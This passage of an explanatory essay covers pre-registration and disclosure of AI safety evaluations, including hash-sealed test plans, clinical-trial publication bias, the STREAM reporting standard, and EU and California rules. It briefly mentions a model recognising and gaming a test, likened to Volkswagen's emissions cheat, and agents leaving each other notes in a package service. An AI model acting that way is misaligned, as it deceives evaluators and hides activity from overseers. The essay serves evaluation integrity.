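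Pre-registration doesn't make a bad test better. A developer could register a test with weak attacks and one attempt per request, follow its plan exactly, and publish a reassuring number that is poor evidence of how the model would hold up against real attackers. Pre-registration also doesn't stop a model from recognising the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests, with limits fixed in advance, because their software detected the test and reduced emissions while it ran.

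A plan can also commit researchers to a mistake. If Gringras had registered the scoring program that misread the word "I", following his plan exactly would have meant reporting the program's error as a finding. Researchers who find such an error should publish both the registered result and the corrected one. Choosing a rule in advance also can't fix a poor measurement, as METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

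### Sealing a plan that must stay secret

Some plans contain questions that are dangerous or would lose their value if a developer trained on them. An evaluator can keep these questions secret and still prove that it fixed them in advance, by first publishing a cryptographic hash of them.

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that give the same string. The evaluator would proceed as follows:

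1. It puts the questions, scoring rules and pass threshold into a file and adds a long random number.
2. It calculates the file's hash and publishes the hash on a dated public record.
3. It runs the test.
4. It gives the file to the public, or to a trusted body such as a government institute, which recalculates the hash and checks that it matches.

The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents. If the file held only a pass threshold between 1 and 40, anyone could hash all 40 possibilities and see which one matched.

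An evaluator that wants to reveal only a sample can hash each question separately. Suppose it has 500 questions and lets an outsider choose ten to inspect. If it had secretly replaced a fifth of the questions after seeing the results, there would be about an 89% chance that at least one of the ten failed to match its hash.

A hash proves that a file existed on a certain date, but not that it was the only one. A developer could seal 20 plans with different thresholds and later open the one under which its model passed. To prevent this, the registry needs to list every sealed plan under the developer's name, with its subject and a date for opening it. Readers could then see which plans the developer never opened.

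A registry can also keep the plan itself private for a time. *What Does a Harness Repair?* registered its plan on 3 November 2026 under an embargo until July 2027, published the plan's hash, and promised to end the embargo when the paper was posted. An embargo is simpler than managing secret files, but it requires trust in the registry's security, so it is a poor choice for instructions that could help someone build a weapon.

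### What happened in clinical trials

Medicine has decades of experience with selective release and with rules against it. Erick Turner and colleagues measured selective release in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008). Drug companies had to submit their trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get a drug approved, so the FDA had results that never appeared in journals. The researchers obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for matching journal articles.

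| The FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, when the true figure was 51%. The drugs also looked 32% more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data. The study could not show whether companies had failed to submit the bad results or journals had rejected them.

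Some researchers also changed what counted as success. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* examined 105 antidepressant trials, including the same 74. Articles on ten negative trials presented them as positive by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or swapping the main outcome with a secondary one. Readers could not have detected this without the FDA's records of the original plans.

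Public registration should make both practices harder. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Researchers had preregistered none of the 30 trials published before 2000 and all 25 of those published later. The share that found a significant benefit on the main outcome fell from 57% (17 of 30) to 8% (2 of 25).

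Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. Without registration, those teams might have presented that outcome as the main one, and the share of positive trials might have looked much as it did before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin checked some other explanations for the fall. Tougher comparisons don't explain it, because the later trials compared treatments with placebos about as often as the earlier ones (64% against 60%). A change in the main outcomes doesn't explain it either. About half of the earlier trials, but only four of the later ones, used a main outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the condition of the arteries, which a drug can improve without preventing heart attacks. But among trials whose main outcome was death or a serious event such as a stroke, the number showing a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

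Medical care also improved over the period, which made it harder for a new treatment to improve on existing care, and the institute became more involved in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin therefore say their study cannot show that registration caused the fall. They are right to be cautious, and a drop this large probably had several causes.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) followed up the 2008 study by examining 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. By their count, journals reported 47% of the negative trials accurately, up from 11% in the earlier study. The journals overstated the drugs' effect by about a fifth, compared with about a third before.

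Their list of trials contains a more direct clue about registration. Journals accurately reported six of the eight negative trials with a public registry number, but only one of the seven without one. The other six were unpublished. Five of those six tested the same drug, so its maker's habits could explain much of the difference, but the pattern is what one would expect if registration made results harder to hide.

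Researchers often ignored the new registration rules. *Registration of published randomized trials* combined 19 studies and estimated that the registered share of published trials rose from 25% in 2005 to only 52% in 2015. A registry works only if somebody refuses unregistered results, as many medical journals now do.

### Where AI testing differs

A developer may replace an AI model within weeks, while a drug keeps the same chemical formula for decades. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* found that the median time to report results on the main US registry fell from 29 months for trials in 2007 to 10 months for those in 2020. The fall may be partly because slow trials from 2020 had not yet reported. Even ten months would be too long to wait for results on a model that customers use for half a year.

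Evaluators can register a test before the model to be tested exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives the result they want. The team tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, then registered its data, configurations, exclusion rules and thresholds on 25 March 2026. It ran the formal test on the first eligible model released afterwards, Grok 4.20, and treated five later models as exploratory follow-ups. A safety evaluator could register a break-in test in the same way and run it as soon as the next model arrived. The evaluator would need to seal the questions, because a developer that could read the plan could train the model to pass.

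Many safety tests also have no hypothesis to register. Nobody at OpenAI could have planned in April 2026 to check whether agents would leave each other notes in a software package service, because nobody had thought of it. Testers need freedom to follow up strange behaviour. They can label such findings as exploratory, then register a new test to measure how common the behaviour is. An exploratory finding can justify a delay by itself if it shows danger, but it deserves much less weight if it suggests safety, because the testers may have stopped looking.

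Secretly running a study before registering it is also easier in AI than in medicine. Kaplan and Irvin chose large clinical trials partly because researchers rarely leave them unpublished. An AI developer can run a safety test overnight on its own computers, register the plan the next morning and run the test again. Only an evaluator who can inspect the company's logs could discover the first run.

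### The STREAM standard

A team can follow its plan and still describe the test so briefly that nobody can check it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what a system card should include about question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological danger. They developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders.

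The criteria cover the threat that the test addresses, how the testers built and scored it, how they elicited the model's abilities, the results, the comparison with human experts, and the conclusions. A developer should give the exact version tested, the safeguards in place, the number of runs and the uncertainty. It should also disclose how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, whether they had any notable disagreements, what result would have proved its conclusion wrong, and whether it registered that condition in advance.

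If a detail is too dangerous to publish, STREAM recommends that the developer show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the system card. Readers then know that the detail exists and that someone outside the company has seen it.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the standard to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across the three cards, 16 of the 23 criteria were met at least partly for at least one test, eight of them in full. No card met the other seven. Individual tests met far fewer criteria. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 card met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the best-documented test in the Gemini card met 5 of 19. The o3 card met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22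 for another.

None of the cards gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete result that would have overturned its conclusion. Omitting such a result is the most like failing to pre-register, since a reader can't tell whether any score would have changed the company's verdict.

When a developer doesn't explain its choice of test format, readers can miss differences between models. OpenAI's card reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving laboratory problems in virology, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one right answer. When the test's makers required models to pick every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have followed that method, because it was unpublished when the card was released, but it could have warned readers that the easier version might no longer separate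 strong models.

All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were judging the cards by their own standard. For most tests, two of them scored the card separately before all three resolved any disagreements, and they invited the companies to object. The cards came out before STREAM did, so the comparison can't show whether the standard changed anyone's behaviour. These cards were among the most detailed of their time, so the average card would probably have scored worse.

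### What the law requires

STREAM and the access agreements in the previous section are voluntary, but the European Union and California legally require some testing and disclosure.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out in detail how a developer can comply. Developers may comply another way, but those that sign the code commit to its terms. California's SB 53 relies mainly on publication.

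| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Full assessment before release, with a report to the EU's AI Office by release or, with its agreement, up to 15 business days later | Public report no later than release |
| Re-testing | Before a deliberate, material change reaches customers; an updated report at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | A new report for a substantially modified model |
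| Outside review | Required, with two exemptions | Not required, but large developers must disclose any that took place |
| What the public sees | A summary, if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks | The results of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk |
| What the developer may redact | From the public version, sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards; from the AI Office's version, only what national security law requires | Trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
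| In force | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 |

The code addresses several of the biases described in earlier sections. A developer must give the AI Office all evaluation results relevant to the main risks, including scores across model versions and test settings. On a plain reading, a developer whose model failed a test four times and passed on the fifth would have to report all five results. The developer must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder to show only flattering examples.

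The code treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, far more than the few days some outside testers have had. It also requires developers to define measurable risk levels in a written framework, confirm the framework at least two weeks before release, and log any later changes. This is close to registering a pass threshold, but a company could finish its tests three weeks before release and set the threshold afterwards. The code also doesn't require the company to register the number of runs or the judge.

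Researchers who test a model after its release also get some protection. Developers must give an adequate number of them free access, may not train on their questions without permission, and may not retaliate against those who follow basic rules. Developers also can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

The exemptions could weaken these duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer does not need outside evaluators if it has shown that the model is comparably safe to an existing one, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The developer judges comparable safety largely from quick benchmarks, so a test that underestimates the new model could also exempt the model from the outside review that would have found the error.

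The code gives the regulator far more information than it gives the public. The antidepressant trials show the risk of this arrangement, because the journals misled doctors even though the FDA had the full results. A well-informed regulator can still stop a dangerous release, but customers and independent researchers will have a distorted picture unless the regulator publishes what it knows.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) notes that California's SB 53 makes developers publish information on their websites, whereas the EU has them report to regulators. But a large developer must disclose only the assessments it carries out under its own safety framework, so a developer that plans few tests has little to report. The law firm ZwillGen adds that SB 53 left out the annual outside audits in SB 1047, a stricter bill that the state's governor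 vetoed in 2024.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that without outside verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in egregious cases. It quotes an expert report commissioned by the governor, which concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" and cited the tobacco industry's distortion of evidence about smoking. Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for stricter rules, but its argument is sound, since officials can't ask for results they don't know exist.

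OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without its own system card two months after SB 53 took effect. Whether the law required one may depend on definitions, because a separate report may not have been required if Pro was the same underlying model with more computing power.

Both sets of rules are recent, so there has been little time to see whether they work. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not demand information, require access to a model or order a recall until a year after the EU rules took effect.

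### Cost, delay and the incentive not to look

Writing a plan takes little work compared with running the test, because the team has to make most of the decisions anyway. Larger samples, outside evaluators and repeated reports are much more expensive. The EU code lets smaller companies give less detail. This is reasonable given their budgets but less so given the risks, since a small company's model could be just as dangerous as a large one's.

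The objection about delay is stronger when companies release models a month or two apart, because twenty business days could take up most of that gap. Developers can reduce the delay by registering the plan during training and doing the slow work on earlier checkpoints, and the code lets them reuse any earlier assessment that still applies. If a company still has no time to test a model properly, the rule is meant to delay the release.

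Rules can also turn into box-ticking. A system card could satisfy every STREAM criterion while describing an easy test, because the standard covers how a test is reported and not how good it is. Full reporting would at least let an expert see that the test was easy. The danger is greater if a regulator only checks that every item has been completed and nobody with the right expertise reads the answers.

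The most serious objection is that a duty to publish bad results gives developers a reason not to look for them. This is likely to happen when the law requires publication but lets the company choose the tests, as SB 53 largely does. The EU code reduces the problem by requiring companies that sign it to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation.

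Informal tests are harder to protect. An engineer who notices something odd may decide against investigating if the result would have to go into a public report. Regulators could let companies share exploratory findings in confidence and require publication only after a registered test confirms them, with a deadline for completing that test. The EU code already states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and extending that principle to bad test results would give the engineer less reason to avoid investigating.
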